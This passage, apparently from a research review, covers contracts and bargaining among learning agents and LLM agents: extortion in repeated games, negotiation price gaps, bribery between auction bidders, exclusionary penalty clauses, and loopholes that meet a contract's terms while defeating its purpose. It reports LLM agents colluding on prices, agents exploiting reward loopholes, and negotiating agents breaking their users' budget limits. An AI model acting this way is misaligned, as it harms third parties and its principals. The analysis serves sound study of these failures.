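Meulemans and colleagues found similar results with neural networks that learned from experience. Each series consisted of 20 games of ten rounds, and the naive learner updated its policy after every game. Learning-aware agents that trained only against naive learners first got them to cooperate, then exploited their cooperation towards the end of the series. This resembles the pay-then-stop contract and may have relied on the same weakness, because every series had the same length.

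In the mixed version, three quarters of a learning-aware agent's opponents were naive. The agent had to infer which kind it was facing from how the opponent played. It learned to extort naive opponents and cooperate with other learning-aware agents. Several earlier training methods failed in the same setting, so the result depends on the algorithm as well as the mixture of opponents.

The researchers also tested a game in which two agents pick apples next to a river. Dirt in the river slows the growth of apples, and each agent would rather pick apples while the other cleans. An agent can also "zap" the other, which freezes it for five steps. Learning-aware agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and zap less. The naive learners did an unfair share of the work, but they benefited from the cleaner river and earned more than they did with partners trained by the other methods.

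Mutual extortion does not always lead to cooperation. An older method called LOLA trains an agent to anticipate its opponent's next learning steps. Meulemans and colleagues found that two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few steps ahead, but when they looked many steps ahead, each kept trying to extort the other and both received low rewards.

### Agents that adapt during a game

In the 2024 experiments, naive learners changed only between games. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can adapt within a game by using its history, while their parameters stay fixed until the game ends. Language models can adapt to a conversation in a similar way.

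The agents were small neural networks that played 100-round games with the same payoffs as before. They played half their games against another learning agent and half against an opponent with five fixed, randomly chosen probabilities, without knowing which kind of opponent they had. The researchers used two training methods. One was A2C, a standard form of trial and error. In the other, PPI, the agent learned to predict how a game would continue and favoured actions it predicted would lead to high rewards.

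With both methods, the learning agents learned to cooperate with each other. But they ended up defecting if the researchers told them what kind of opponent they faced, or if they trained only against another learning agent. Weis and colleagues conclude that the agents need to practise working out who they are playing, and support this explanation by testing it in stages.

First, they trained an agent only against the fixed opponents. It learned to identify an opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best response. The researchers then froze this agent, so that it could still adapt within a game but no longer learn between games, and trained a new agent against it.

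The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, which looked for its best response, by making cooperation the best response available. With PPI, the new agent earned about 0.9 per round, less than the 1 from mutual cooperation but more than the frozen agent earned. With A2C, it earned about 1.25. If that is the average over a whole game, the payoffs imply that the frozen agent got at most 0.5 per round.

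Finally, the researchers had two extorters play each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation during a game, and training then reinforced the change from one game to the next. The PPI agents became cooperative. The A2C agents also became more cooperative at first, but some pairs later returned to mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

An agent that adapts quickly to its partner can do well against many opponents, but a patient partner can exploit how it adapts. This may matter for language models, which adapt to what they read without further training. Weis and colleagues suggest that training such models with diverse partners could lead them to cooperate. Their experiments used much smaller networks and only the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so there is no direct evidence that larger models can be exploited this way or that diverse partners would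 make them cooperate.

### When a weaker language model bargains with a stronger one

Studies of negotiation give more direct evidence about language models. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over the prices of real electronic devices, vehicles and homes. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, for up to 30 rounds per negotiation.

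The researchers then measured what a weaker model costs its user. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared prices in 39 negotiations that ended in a deal with every pairing.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price | Average price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | About 2% higher |
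| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | About 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | About 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | About 7% lower |

A weak seller cost its user much more than a weak buyer did. The average price was over $1.2 million in every pairing, so the last column mostly reflects the most expensive products.

The effect on profit can be far larger than the effect on price. Suppose a product retails for 100 and costs the seller 75. A 6.1% discount leaves the seller a profit of about 19, but a 17.4% discount leaves only about 8. Across the main experiment, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5 when selling the same products.

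Zhu and colleagues compared six versions of Qwen2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and found that the larger versions generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may bargain differently. Instructions may also matter more than capability, as they did in Liang and Xu's negotiations, so a user who tells a strong model to settle quickly could still get a poor deal.

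### Poor bargaining and misunderstanding

An agent that accepts bad terms may still understand them. A responder that accepts the earlier prisoner's dilemma contract with a fee of 0.9 still gains 0.1, so it may just have failed to get a larger share. If it accepts a fee of 1.1, it ends up 0.1 worse off than if it had refused. It may have misread the contract, miscalculated or ignored its instructions, or it may still be learning how much it would get by refusing.

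The price experiments contain a rough version of this test, because agents had instructions to reject any deal above the buyer's budget or below the seller's cost.

| Model | Deals over budget, as buyer | Deals below cost, as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |

The two weakest models in the table broke their users' limits most often, but better negotiators did not always respect those limits more. Zhu and colleagues rate o3 as the strongest negotiator overall, yet as a buyer it went over budget more often than GPT-4o-mini.

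These breaches are only indirect evidence of misunderstanding. The researchers did not ask the agents to explain the terms or calculate what a deal was worth, so an agent that went over budget may have understood the price. The weaker models in Liang and Xu's study that signed loss-making contracts may also have understood the terms. A researcher could test this by asking an agent to calculate its payoffs from accepting and refusing before it decides. If it calculates them correctly and still accepts a loss, the problem is its decision rather than its understanding.

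Some buyers even paid more than the retail price, mostly when they had large budgets. Often the seller asked how much the buyer could spend, the buyer revealed its budget, and the seller raised its price towards that figure, which the buyer accepted. The buyers had the retail price and instructions to get the lowest price they could, which was enough information to recognize a bad deal. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this mistake.

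Zhu and colleagues also report that buyers with larger budgets got smaller discounts, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest average discounts. They suggest that these buyers stopped bargaining once the price was within budget. But part of the gap would exist even if every buyer bargained equally hard, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only make a valid purchase at a discount.

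## Contracts that harm third parties

Both parties to a contract can understand it and gain from it while it harms someone else. Suppose the two agents in the prisoner's dilemma set prices for rival shops. Cooperating means keeping the price high, and defecting means undercutting the other shop. The contract that fines a defector 1.5 is now a cartel agreement with a penalty for price cuts. It raises the shops' total payoff from −4 to −2, as before. But if high prices cost the customers 3, the shops and customers together are worse off by 1.

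The welfare theorem does not rule this out. Christoffersen and colleagues define welfare as the sum of the rewards of the agents in the game, and only those agents can veto a contract. The customers are part of the environment, so by the theorem's measure the cartel is the best possible outcome. The researchers' experiments could not have detected such harm either, because every agent that earned a reward was also a party to the contract.

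Economists often use "efficient" in a narrow sense. Segal (1999), in *Contracting with Externalities*, calls an outcome efficient if it maximises the joint surplus of the contracting parties. He warns that this definition has no normative appeal when the contract also affects people outside it, such as final consumers.

### Paying a rival to bid nothing

Automated bidding in online advertising auctions is the main example in the work of Kolumbus and colleagues. In their model, each user has a no-regret agent that plays a game many times. Before play starts, the user chooses a payment policy, which fixes how much its agent will pay each of the others after every possible combination of actions. Agent *i* then learns from the payoff

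uᵢ(*s*) + Σⱼ [pⱼᵢ(*s*) − pᵢⱼ(*s*)],

where *s* is the combination of actions in that round, uᵢ(*s*) is the agent's payoff from the game itself, and pᵢⱼ(*s*) is what agent *i* pays agent *j*. As in Jackson and Wilkie's model, nobody has to accept a promise of payment for it to take effect. The seller runs the auction but takes no part in the payments.

Suppose two bidders compete in every round for an identical item, worth 1 to the high bidder and 0.5 to the low bidder. In a second-price auction, if both bid these values, the high bidder wins and pays 0.5.

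The high bidder can do better with the following policy:

- If its own agent bids 1, it pays the low bidder 0.1 for bidding zero and nothing for any other bid.
- If its own agent bids anything else, it pays the low bidder 5.

The high bidder's agent learns to always bid 1, because any other bid costs it 5. To win, the low bidder would now have to bid more than 1 and pay 1 for an item worth 0.5. A losing bid above zero earns it nothing, while a bid of zero earns it 0.1, so it learns to bid zero. The high bidder then gets the item for free.

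| Second-price auction | High bidder | Low bidder | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both bid their true values | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| With the payment policy | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

Once the agents have learned, nobody pays the promised 5. The promise stops the low bidder's user from paying the high bidder's agent to bid low. If no policy can promise more than 5, the low bidder can at most cancel the promise, and Kolumbus and colleagues prove that the low bidder would not profit from trying.

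Any payment above zero makes zero the low bidder's best bid, so the high bidder can keep almost all of the item's value. But learners respond as slowly to small payments as they do to small gains from a contract, so the seller still earns something at first, though its average revenue per round approaches zero in a long game.

The theorem holds for every no-regret algorithm and any number of bidders, as long as the two highest values differ. But the payments probably cause less of the seller's loss than the theorem suggests, because no-regret bidders in second-price auctions do not settle on their true values even without payments. Once the high bidder's agent bids above 0.5, every losing bid earns the low bidder zero, so it has no reason to bid as much as 0.5. The seller would therefore have earned less than 0.5 anyway.

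The total in the table stays at 1 because the item still goes to the bidder who values it most. If a researcher counted only the bidders, their total would double from 0.5 to 1, and the payment policy would appear to solve a social dilemma.

### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. Without payments, mean-based learners with the same values can converge only to an outcome in which the high bidder wins at a price of about 0.5.

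Now suppose the high bidder pays the low bidder an amount η whenever the low bidder bids zero. If the low bidder takes the money, the high bidder can also bid close to zero. But the low bidder could then win the item with a tiny bid, so neither side settles on a single bid. In equilibrium, both bid between 0 and 0.5 − η, and the chance that each bids *x* or less is

- η/(0.5 − *x*) for the high bidder
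- (0.5 + η)/(1 − *x*) for the low bidder.

The high bidder's payoff is 0.5 + η(0.5 − η). This is largest when the payment η is 0.25, half the item's value to the low bidder. At that payment, the high bidder bids zero half the time, and the low bidder bids zero three quarters of the time. The low bidder wins about 18% of the auctions, and the seller's average revenue falls by about 80%.

| First-price auction | High bidder | Low bidder | Seller | Total |
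|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Payment of 0.25 for a zero bid | 0.5625 | 0.25 | About 0.10 | About 0.91 |

The bidder that receives the payment gains four times as much as the bidder that makes it. The seller loses about 0.40, but the bidders together gain only about 0.31. The remaining 0.09 is lost because the item sometimes goes to the bidder that values it less. Kolumbus and colleagues calculate that this waste can reach 8.96% of the total when the low bidder's value is about 51% of the high bidder's.

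The researchers simulated these auctions with agents that used Hedge, a version of multiplicative weights. Over 100,000 auctions, the agents' bids closely followed the predicted pattern, as did the share of auctions each agent won when the researchers varied the two values. Two other learning algorithms gave similar results. The researchers set the payment themselves, so the simulations show how learners respond to a bribe but not whether an agent would discover that bribing is profitable.

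If the low bidder's user promises nothing in return, the high bidder's best policy is to pay 0.25. When both users choose policies, the high bidder can still return whatever it receives and pay 0.25, so no equilibrium gives it less than 0.5625. Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium with two bidders, both bidders do better than they would without payments and the seller earns less revenue.

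More competition protects the seller. Suppose a third bidder values the item at 0.4. The high bidder can still pay the second-highest bidder to bid low, but neither gains by bidding below 0.4, because the third bidder would then win. The best payment falls to 0.05 and raises the high bidder's payoff from 0.5 to only about 0.504, while the seller still gets at least 0.4. This calculation assumes that the high bidder pays only one rival, whereas in the second-price theorem it pays all of them.

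### Why not paying is unstable

Kolumbus and colleagues call a game stable if no user gains by introducing payments when nobody else uses them. Neither auction is stable, because the high bidder gains by being the first to pay. The gain is 0.4 in the second-price auction, measured against true bids, and 0.0625 in the first-price auction.

For games with a finite number of actions, the researchers work out when a user gains by paying the other agents to reach a particular outcome. Let *x* be how the agents play without payments and *y* the outcome that user *i* wants. Paying for *y* is profitable if

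w(*y*) − w(*x*) > Σⱼ [bⱼ(*y*) − uⱼ(*x*)],

where w is the players' total payoff, the sum covers every player except *i*, and bⱼ(*y*) is the most that player *j* could get while the others play *y*. In other words, the players' total gain must exceed what it costs to satisfy everyone else.

In a second-price auction with bids in whole cents, let *x* be true bids and *y* be bids of 1 and zero. Moving from *x* to *y* raises the bidders' total payoff by 0.5. The low bidder got nothing under *x* and would gain nothing by outbidding an agent that bids 1, so a tiny bribe is enough to satisfy it, which makes the bribe profitable. The condition does not include the seller, so a bribe that costs the seller a great deal is as attractive to the bidders as one that harms nobody.

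Contracts can also harm a player in the game. The guarantee that payments leave neither player worse off covers only two-player games. With three or more players, payments between the others may hurt a player who cannot afford to cancel them.

The analysis assumes that users know everyone's payoffs and does not model how they would find a profitable policy. But the policies are simple, and similar payments are already common on blockchains, where trading bots pay to have particular transactions processed first. Kolumbus and colleagues describe these payments as largely unregulated and say that some of the strategies the payments support would be illegal in traditional markets. Designers of blockchain fee markets are looking for rules that can withstand agreements made outside the mechanism.

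### Collusion without a contract

Competitors can also keep prices high without any agreement or payment. Each may learn that a price cut brings only a brief gain before the others respond. Kolumbus and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which simple pricing algorithms colluded, and a study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) that found collusion among LLM agents.

The CoopEval experiments by Tewolde and colleagues (2026) suggest how LLM agents might collude. The models cooperated much more when the same players met repeatedly, even when they had no way to sign a contract. The games were social dilemmas rather than markets, but in a market where defecting means cutting a price, the same cooperation would be tacit collusion.

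A contract makes collusion easier because it changes the payoff in every round. A bidder that receives 0.1 for bidding zero has an immediate incentive to do so, regardless of future rewards or retaliation. By contrast, tacit collusion depends on which algorithms the competitors use, because some kinds of no-regret learner allow collusive outcomes and others rule them out.

In first-price auctions, payments between bidders can lead ordinary learners to bid collusively. If the item is worth 1 to both bidders and one pays the other about 0.37 each time the other bids zero, their bids follow the same pattern as in the collusive outcome that gives the seller the least revenue. Theorists have known for about a decade that collusive bidding in these auctions can be consistent with no regret even without payments, but Kolumbus and colleagues know of no natural learning process that leads to it in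 that case.

One proposed test for algorithmic collusion uses swap regret. A bidder paid to bid zero can pass it, because bidding zero is its best action once the payment counts as part of its reward. An inspector would therefore have to check payments as well as bids, but payments, unlike matching prices, leave a record.

### Penalty clauses that keep rivals out

A contract can also harm an outsider by keeping it out of a market. In 1987, the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed how a buyer and a seller could do this with a penalty for breach. The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* work through a simple version of their model.

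A buyer wants one unit of a good and values it at 1. The incumbent seller can make the unit for 0.5. A rival may enter the market later, and its cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

Without a contract, a rival with a cost below 0.5 enters and wins the sale at a price of 0.5, the lowest the incumbent can match. This happens half the time, and the buyer then gains 0.5. Otherwise the incumbent charges 1 and the buyer gains nothing. The buyer and the incumbent therefore each gain 0.25 on average.

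Now the incumbent offers a contract before anyone knows the rival's cost. The buyer agrees to pay 0.75 for the good, or a penalty of 0.5 if it buys elsewhere. To win the sale, a rival must charge no more than 0.25, because the buyer would also have to pay the penalty. So a rival with a cost between 0.25 and 0.5 stays out, even though it could make the good more cheaply than the incumbent.

| | Buyer | Incumbent | Rival | Total |
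|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| With the contract | 0.25 | 0.3125 | About 0.031 | About 0.594 |

The buyer pays 0.75 no matter who supplies the good, so it gets only its fallback payoff, and the incumbent takes the entire gain from the contract. The rival loses more than the incumbent gains.

The incumbent profits from the penalty by collecting it when a rival enters and by making the sale when the rival stays out. A higher penalty brings in more money from each rival that enters, but fewer rivals enter.

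| Penalty | Rival's highest possible price | Chance of entry | Incumbent's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 25% | 0.3125 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0% | 0.25 |

A penalty of 0.75 would keep out every rival, but the incumbent would earn no more than without a contract. It earns the most by letting in the most efficient rivals and taking part of their profit. Bolton (1986), in *The role of contracts in industrial organisation theory*, had already concluded that such long-term contracts are socially inefficient and prevent some entry but never all.

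Economists of the Chicago school had argued that contracts like this would not be profitable, because a buyer would demand compensation for giving up the benefits of competition. In the example, the contract compensates the buyer with a guaranteed price of 0.75 instead of a possible price of 1. The incumbent can afford this because the compensation comes out of the rival's profit, so the rival must have some profit to lose. If many equally efficient rivals were competing for the sale, they would already be selling at cost, and the penalty could not push their price any lower.

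Renegotiation is a more serious problem for the theory. Suppose the rival's cost turns out to be 0.4. Under the contract, the rival stays out and the incumbent earns 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. If the incumbent cut the penalty to 0.3, the rival could enter and charge 0.45. The incumbent would collect 0.3, the rival would earn 0.05, and the buyer would still pay 0.75 in total. Since nobody would lose, the incumbent has a good reason to cut the penalty.

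Spier and Whinston (1995) explain in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract* that Aghion and Bolton's result fails if the model adds only renegotiation, but holds if it also adds investment in the relationship. If the rival has market power and a court cannot verify the seller's cost, the parties set the penalty higher than is socially desirable.

For software agents, it therefore matters whether the parties can change a contract after signing it. A program that enforces a contract without allowing amendments gives both sides certainty, but it also prevents the incumbent from letting in a more efficient rival later. Designers could allow changes that both parties approve, but this would not help a rival whose entry would hurt the incumbent more than the rival could afford to pay.

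### Locking up enough customers

When a market has many buyers, an incumbent can exclude a rival without charging a penalty. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) describes a market with 100 customers in which a rival needs at least 15 to operate efficiently. If 86 customers promise to buy only from the incumbent, the remaining 14 are too few for the rival to enter. A customer who expects enough others to sign loses nothing by signing too, so the incumbent may get the promises for almost nothing.

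The outcome depends on what customers expect. Learners that started out signing half the time would probably learn to refuse, because about 50 of the 100 would sign, the rival would enter, and those who had refused would get a lower price. But if they started out signing 95% of the time, the rival would almost never enter, so they would have little chance to learn that refusing can get them a lower price.

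The incumbent may be able to exclude the rival even if customers are not so pessimistic. Segal lists this kind of exclusive dealing as an application of his model. Suppose the incumbent earns 1 from each of 100 customers at the monopoly price, and each customer would be 1.1 better off at the competitive price. The incumbent pays 86 customers 1.1 each to sign, which costs 94.6. It then earns 100 from all the customers, because the 14 who didn't sign have no other seller. Its profit is 5.4, compared with nothing if the rival had entered.

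The 86 customers who signed are no worse off than if the rival had entered. The other 14 lose a total of 15.4, although they were never offered a contract to accept or refuse. The customers and the incumbent together lose 10, and the rival also loses its business.

Exclusion can be even easier when each buyer is too small to affect whether a rival enters. *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers* (Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser, 2017) analyses fees that customers pay to leave a supplier. In the model, an incumbent can profitably use these fees to keep out a more efficient rival, however large the rival's advantage. Banning the fees benefits consumers. It also raises total welfare, unless the rival is only slightly more efficient.

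### How contracts with some agents make refusal worse for others

Segal's general model explains why these contracts can be profitable even when they reduce the total. One party, the principal, offers a separate contract to each of several agents. An agent that refuses still has to live with the contracts that the others sign. If *x* describes all the contracts, the most that the principal can earn is

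W(*x*) − Σⱼ Fⱼ(*x*),

where W(*x*) is the total payoff of the principal and the agents, and Fⱼ(*x*) is what agent *j* would get by refusing while the others accept. The proposer in the welfare theorem has almost the same limit. But there, a single refusal cancels the contract for everyone, so each fallback payoff is fixed and the proposer can gain only by raising the total. In Segal's model, the principal can also gain by pushing down what agents get if they refuse.

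For example, a factory needs one neighbour's permission for each unit of waste it releases, and each of its three neighbours can permit one unit. A unit is worth 2 to the factory and costs every neighbour 1, so each unit does more harm than good. The factory offers each neighbour 1.1 for permission.

| Neighbours who sign | Factory's profit | Payoff of each signer | Payoff of each non-signer |
|---|---|---|---|
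| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −0.9 | −2 |
| 3 | 2.7 | −1.9 | – |

A neighbour gains 0.1 by signing, whatever the others do, because it receives 1.1 and suffers only 1 from the unit it permits. All three therefore sign, and each ends with −1.9 instead of the 0 it would have had if nobody had signed. No-regret learners would reach the same result, since signing is the dominant action. The factory has turned its neighbours' choices into a prisoner's dilemma. In Bono and Wolpert's work, an outsider can do the same by signing contracts with both players.

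Each neighbour could veto its own contract, but not the other neighbours' contracts that harmed it. If any one neighbour could have blocked all the waste, the factory would have had to pay each of them at least 3 to accept three units. The payments would have totalled at least 9, more than the 6 that getting rid of the waste was worth to the factory, so there would have been no deal.

Segal proves that if contracts do not affect the agents who refuse them, the principal chooses what is best for the whole group. The principal generally signs too many contracts if they harm those who refuse, and too few if they help. This assumes that the group's total payoff depends only on the total amount of trade and that the principal trades with every agent in equal steps. His examples of harmful contracts include voters selling their votes to someone with an inefficient policy and workers promising their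 employer not to join a union.

The principal can do even better if each agent's contract can depend on how the others respond. It then chooses the best outcome for the group and threatens anyone who refuses with the worst punishment available. In the example, the factory could offer to release no waste if every neighbour pays it 2, and otherwise to release one unit for each neighbour that accepted. A neighbour that refused alone would suffer two units of waste, so paying leaves it no worse off. The factory could collect 6 without releasing any waste. The total payoff would be as high as possible, but the neighbours would be slightly worse off than under the harmful contracts.

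This scheme depends on every agent knowing that its own refusal would matter. Segal shows that it breaks down in large groups if agents occasionally fail to respond for unrelated reasons, such as a lost message. Someone will then almost always fail to respond, so one more refusal makes little difference.

### Which harms to outsiders are objectionable?

A contract can harm an outsider without being objectionable, because ordinary competition also harms outsiders. In the example from Aghion and Bolton, an incumbent with no possible rival could charge 1 and earn 0.5. The possibility of entry cuts its expected profit to 0.25. Few people would want to protect the incumbent from this, since the buyer gains 0.25 and total surplus rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

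One test is whether a contract lowers the total payoff of everyone it affects, including third parties. The penalty clause, the factory's contracts and the payments in the first-price auction all do. The payments in the second-price auction don't, because they only move money from the seller to the bidders. But that calculation assumes the seller already has the item. If it cost the seller 0.2 to supply, a seller that earned nothing would stop offering it, and a gain of 0.8 would be lost in every round.

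Another test is where the parties' profit comes from. An efficient rival profits by making the good more cheaply, whereas colluding bidders produce nothing and all their gain in the second-price auction comes from the seller. This test seems closer to what people object to, but it depends on what the seller was entitled to expect. The seller earned 0.5 only because two bidders were competing. If the low bidder had stayed away, the seller would have received nothing, and nobody would say that the high bidder had harmed it. Many people would also accept small buyers bargaining jointly with a powerful seller, although that too mainly shifts money between them.

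Some contracts hurt one outsider and help another. In one of Segal's examples, a manufacturer with no costs supplies two shops, and the retail price is 1 minus the total quantity sold. Together the three firms earn most if the shops sell a total of 0.5 at a price of 0.5. But if one shop has already bought 0.25, the manufacturer and the other shop gain by secretly agreeing on 0.375 instead of 0.25. The price falls to 0.375, which helps customers but cuts the first shop's revenue from 0.125 to about 0.094. A rule that let the first shop veto the deal would protect it, but customers would pay more.

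A penalty clause also does not prove that the parties meant to exclude anyone. Spier and Whinston note that the same clause can protect an investment made for one partner, such as a machine that a supplier builds to one buyer's specifications. Without a penalty, the buyer could switch to a cheaper rival and leave the supplier with a machine it cannot use. To tell the two purposes apart, a regulator would need to know how much the supplier had invested and whether the penalty was larger than necessary to protect that investment.

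## Loopholes: meeting a contract's terms while defeating its purpose

Writing a purpose into a contract is as hard as inferring one from a penalty clause. A court or a program can enforce a term only if it can check whether someone has met the conditions, so a contract meant to clean a river ends up paying for each unit of waste removed.

An agent that only follows its past payoffs can find a loophole without understanding the contract or intending to cheat. In the earlier example, the upstream agent earns 1 per unit. Suppose honest cleaning costs it 0.5 per unit, while tipping waste in and taking it out again costs 0.1, so the payoffs are 0.5 and 0.9. A learner that starts with even odds and uses multiplicative weights with the earlier learning rate of 0.1 chooses the second method 68% of the time after 20 rounds and 87% after 50.

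### Waste, apples and an ambulance

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* includes three games that last many steps, each with a contract that depends on a single simple measure. The loopholes described here come from analysis of the games' rules, and Christoffersen and colleagues did not report that any learner used them.

Cleanup resembles the earlier game in which agents pick apples beside a dirty river. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) specifies that apple growth falls linearly as waste builds up and stops at a saturation point, while new waste keeps appearing at random. Under the contract, the other agents pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes.

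Suppose the river saturates at 100 pieces, one new piece appears per step, and each removal pays 0.2. An agent that removes one piece per step keeps the waste at its current level, high or low.

| Pieces of waste in the river | Cleaner's pay per step | Apple growth compared with a clean river |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 90% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 90 | 0.2 | 10% |

The cleaner earns the same in every row. It may even prefer the dirty river, because each shot of its cleaning beam clears more pieces when the waste within range is dense.

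Some incentives encourage the cleaner to act early. Reducing the waste from 90 pieces to 10 earns it an extra 16, which an agent that discounts future reward prefers to receive sooner. The cleaner may also want apples for itself. But an agent that does not discount could delay this cleaning until the last steps of the game, when little time is left for apples to grow. The contract would also pay an agent for removing waste it had added itself, which is impossible in Cleanup only because the game has no action for adding waste.

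In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more uneaten apples are nearby, according to *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), and a patch that agents have stripped bare does not recover until the next episode. The contract fines an agent for eating an apple that has fewer than 4 other apples within a radius of 5.

In a patch of 20 apples that all lie within that distance of each other, agents can eat 16 without paying a fine, because every apple has at least 4 neighbours until only four apples are left. The fine keeps the patch alive, but at a size where it grows back slowly. Above the threshold, the original dilemma remains, since each agent still gains by eating before the others do. Whoever takes the fifth-last apple pays nothing and leaves everyone else facing a fine for taking any of the last four. If the program counts neighbours before anyone's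 move takes effect, five agents can also take the last five apples in the same step, which destroys the patch without any of them paying a fine.

In Emergency Merge, the ambulance pays each car according to its position at the moment the ambulance passes. Suppose it pays 1.5 for every car length that a car is behind, and hanging back by one length delays the car by one step, which loses it 1. If a car hangs back ten lengths further than it needs to, it collects an extra 15 and loses 10, while the ambulance pays the extra 15 and arrives no sooner. The terms would also let a car block the ambulance for a while before dropping behind it. The ambulance would lose 100 per step, but the car would lose 1 per step too, so it has no reason to do this.

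The experiments measure only total reward, which would not reveal such behaviour. A river with 50 pieces of waste produces many more apples than a saturated one, so the contract would look successful even though a clean river would produce twice as many.

### Why simple contracts leave gaps

The welfare theorem avoids these loopholes by requiring two conditions. The contract space must be rich, meaning agents can agree on any rule that links transfers to the state of the game and everyone's actions. Deviations must also be detectable, meaning any departure from the agreed plan produces a different contract record than the plan would have. The fine in the proof can then apply to every deviation. All deviations are detectable if the contract can depend on the full state and every action, and the plan prescribes one action for each agent in each state.

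A rich contract for Harvest could fine an agent for eating from a patch of 12 apples but not from a patch of 20, and drop the fine in the last few steps, when saving apples no longer helps anyone. A rich contract for Emergency Merge could charge cars for every step of delay they cause. The simple contracts lack this flexibility, so they can't detect many deviations. A cleaner that keeps the river at 90 pieces and one that keeps it at 10 can have identical payment records, because the contract doesn't use the information in the simulation that would distinguish them.

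Learners need simple contracts because they have to find good ones by trial and error. Even a river with 25 cells, each clean or dirty, has about 34 million states. If two agents have eight possible actions each, a fully flexible contract between them needs about 2 billion transfers, while the contract for Cleanup needs one price. A designer could instead write the contract from the proof, which only has to list what each agent should do in every state, but would have to solve the game first to write that list.

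Haupt and colleagues describe choosing a set of contracts as a trade-off between searching for something better and using what agents have already found. But even the richest set will not help if the parties care about something the system does not record, such as whether the water is safe to drink.

### Measured tasks and incomplete contracts

Economists studied this problem in employment long before anyone wrote contracts for learning agents. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) considered workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, teachers may spend less time on skills that the tests don't measure.

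Suppose an agent divides ten hours between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the value of its work is the product of the hours spent on each. An even split is worth 5 × 5 = 25. Nine hours on the measured task and one on the other are worth 9, and ten hours on the measured task are worth nothing. Any payment for measured hours alone pushes the agent towards the worst result, so weak incentives can be better than strong ones. If the agent is willing to work ten hours for a flat wage and does not mind how it spends them, the employer does better to pay that wage and ask for an even split.

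A flat wage relies on an agent that will do some work without being rewarded for it. A learner that maximises reward will instead learn to take the action that takes the least effort, which is usually to do nothing, so its designer may have to choose between distorted effort and no effort.

Contracts also have gaps because nobody can foresee every situation. Economists call such contracts incomplete, and Frydlinger and Hart, in *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, regard this as inevitable in any complex long-term deal. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, distinguish contracts that leave several courses of action open from contracts that turn out to be impossible to carry out. Loopholes come from the open choices, since an agent can pick whichever suits it best. In Sajja and Zimmermann's experiments, LLM agents negotiated catering contracts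 with uncertain prices, spoilage and delivery losses. The agents did not add clauses for these contingencies unless prompted, even where such clauses could have improved the contract.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the same idea to a single AI system, comparing its reward function to an incomplete contract because both leave out part of what people value. Human contracts work despite their gaps because people interpret them with the help of structures outside the text, and they propose studying how to build AI that can do the same. A contract between two learning agents adds a second source of gaps, since each agent's reward then combines its designer's reward function with the transfers that the parties wrote into the contract.

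Better drafting cannot always close the gap between a contract's terms and its purpose. Suppose a group gains 4 when an agent cleans the river in a dry month but loses 2 when it cleans in a wet month, because it should be repairing the banks instead. Dry and wet months are equally likely, and cleaning takes the agent the same effort in both. A contract based only on whether the agent cleaned has to reward cleaning in both kinds of month or in neither, so the group gains an average of 1 or 0 per month. A contract that also depended on the weather could reward cleaning only in dry months, which would raise the average to 2.

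Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, generalise this into a theorem. They consider situations that call for different actions but that a contract cannot tell apart. If every possible rule sometimes leaves self-interested agents with no equilibrium that gives the best outcome, then every rule loses some welfare. This result follows largely from its assumption, which already says that the agents will sometimes fall short. They acknowledge that the assumption does not hold when a contract can depend on everything relevant or attach unlimited payments to the right outcome. Experiments are needed to measure how large the loss is in practice.

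### Keeping the terms and cutting the effort

The same work provides the most direct evidence of a loophole in agreements between agents. Huang and colleagues had LLM agents negotiate a contract, which a coding agent turned into a program that enforced it. Each agent then chose whether to cooperate or defect and whether to put in high or low effort. The contract could depend only on whether an agent cooperated.

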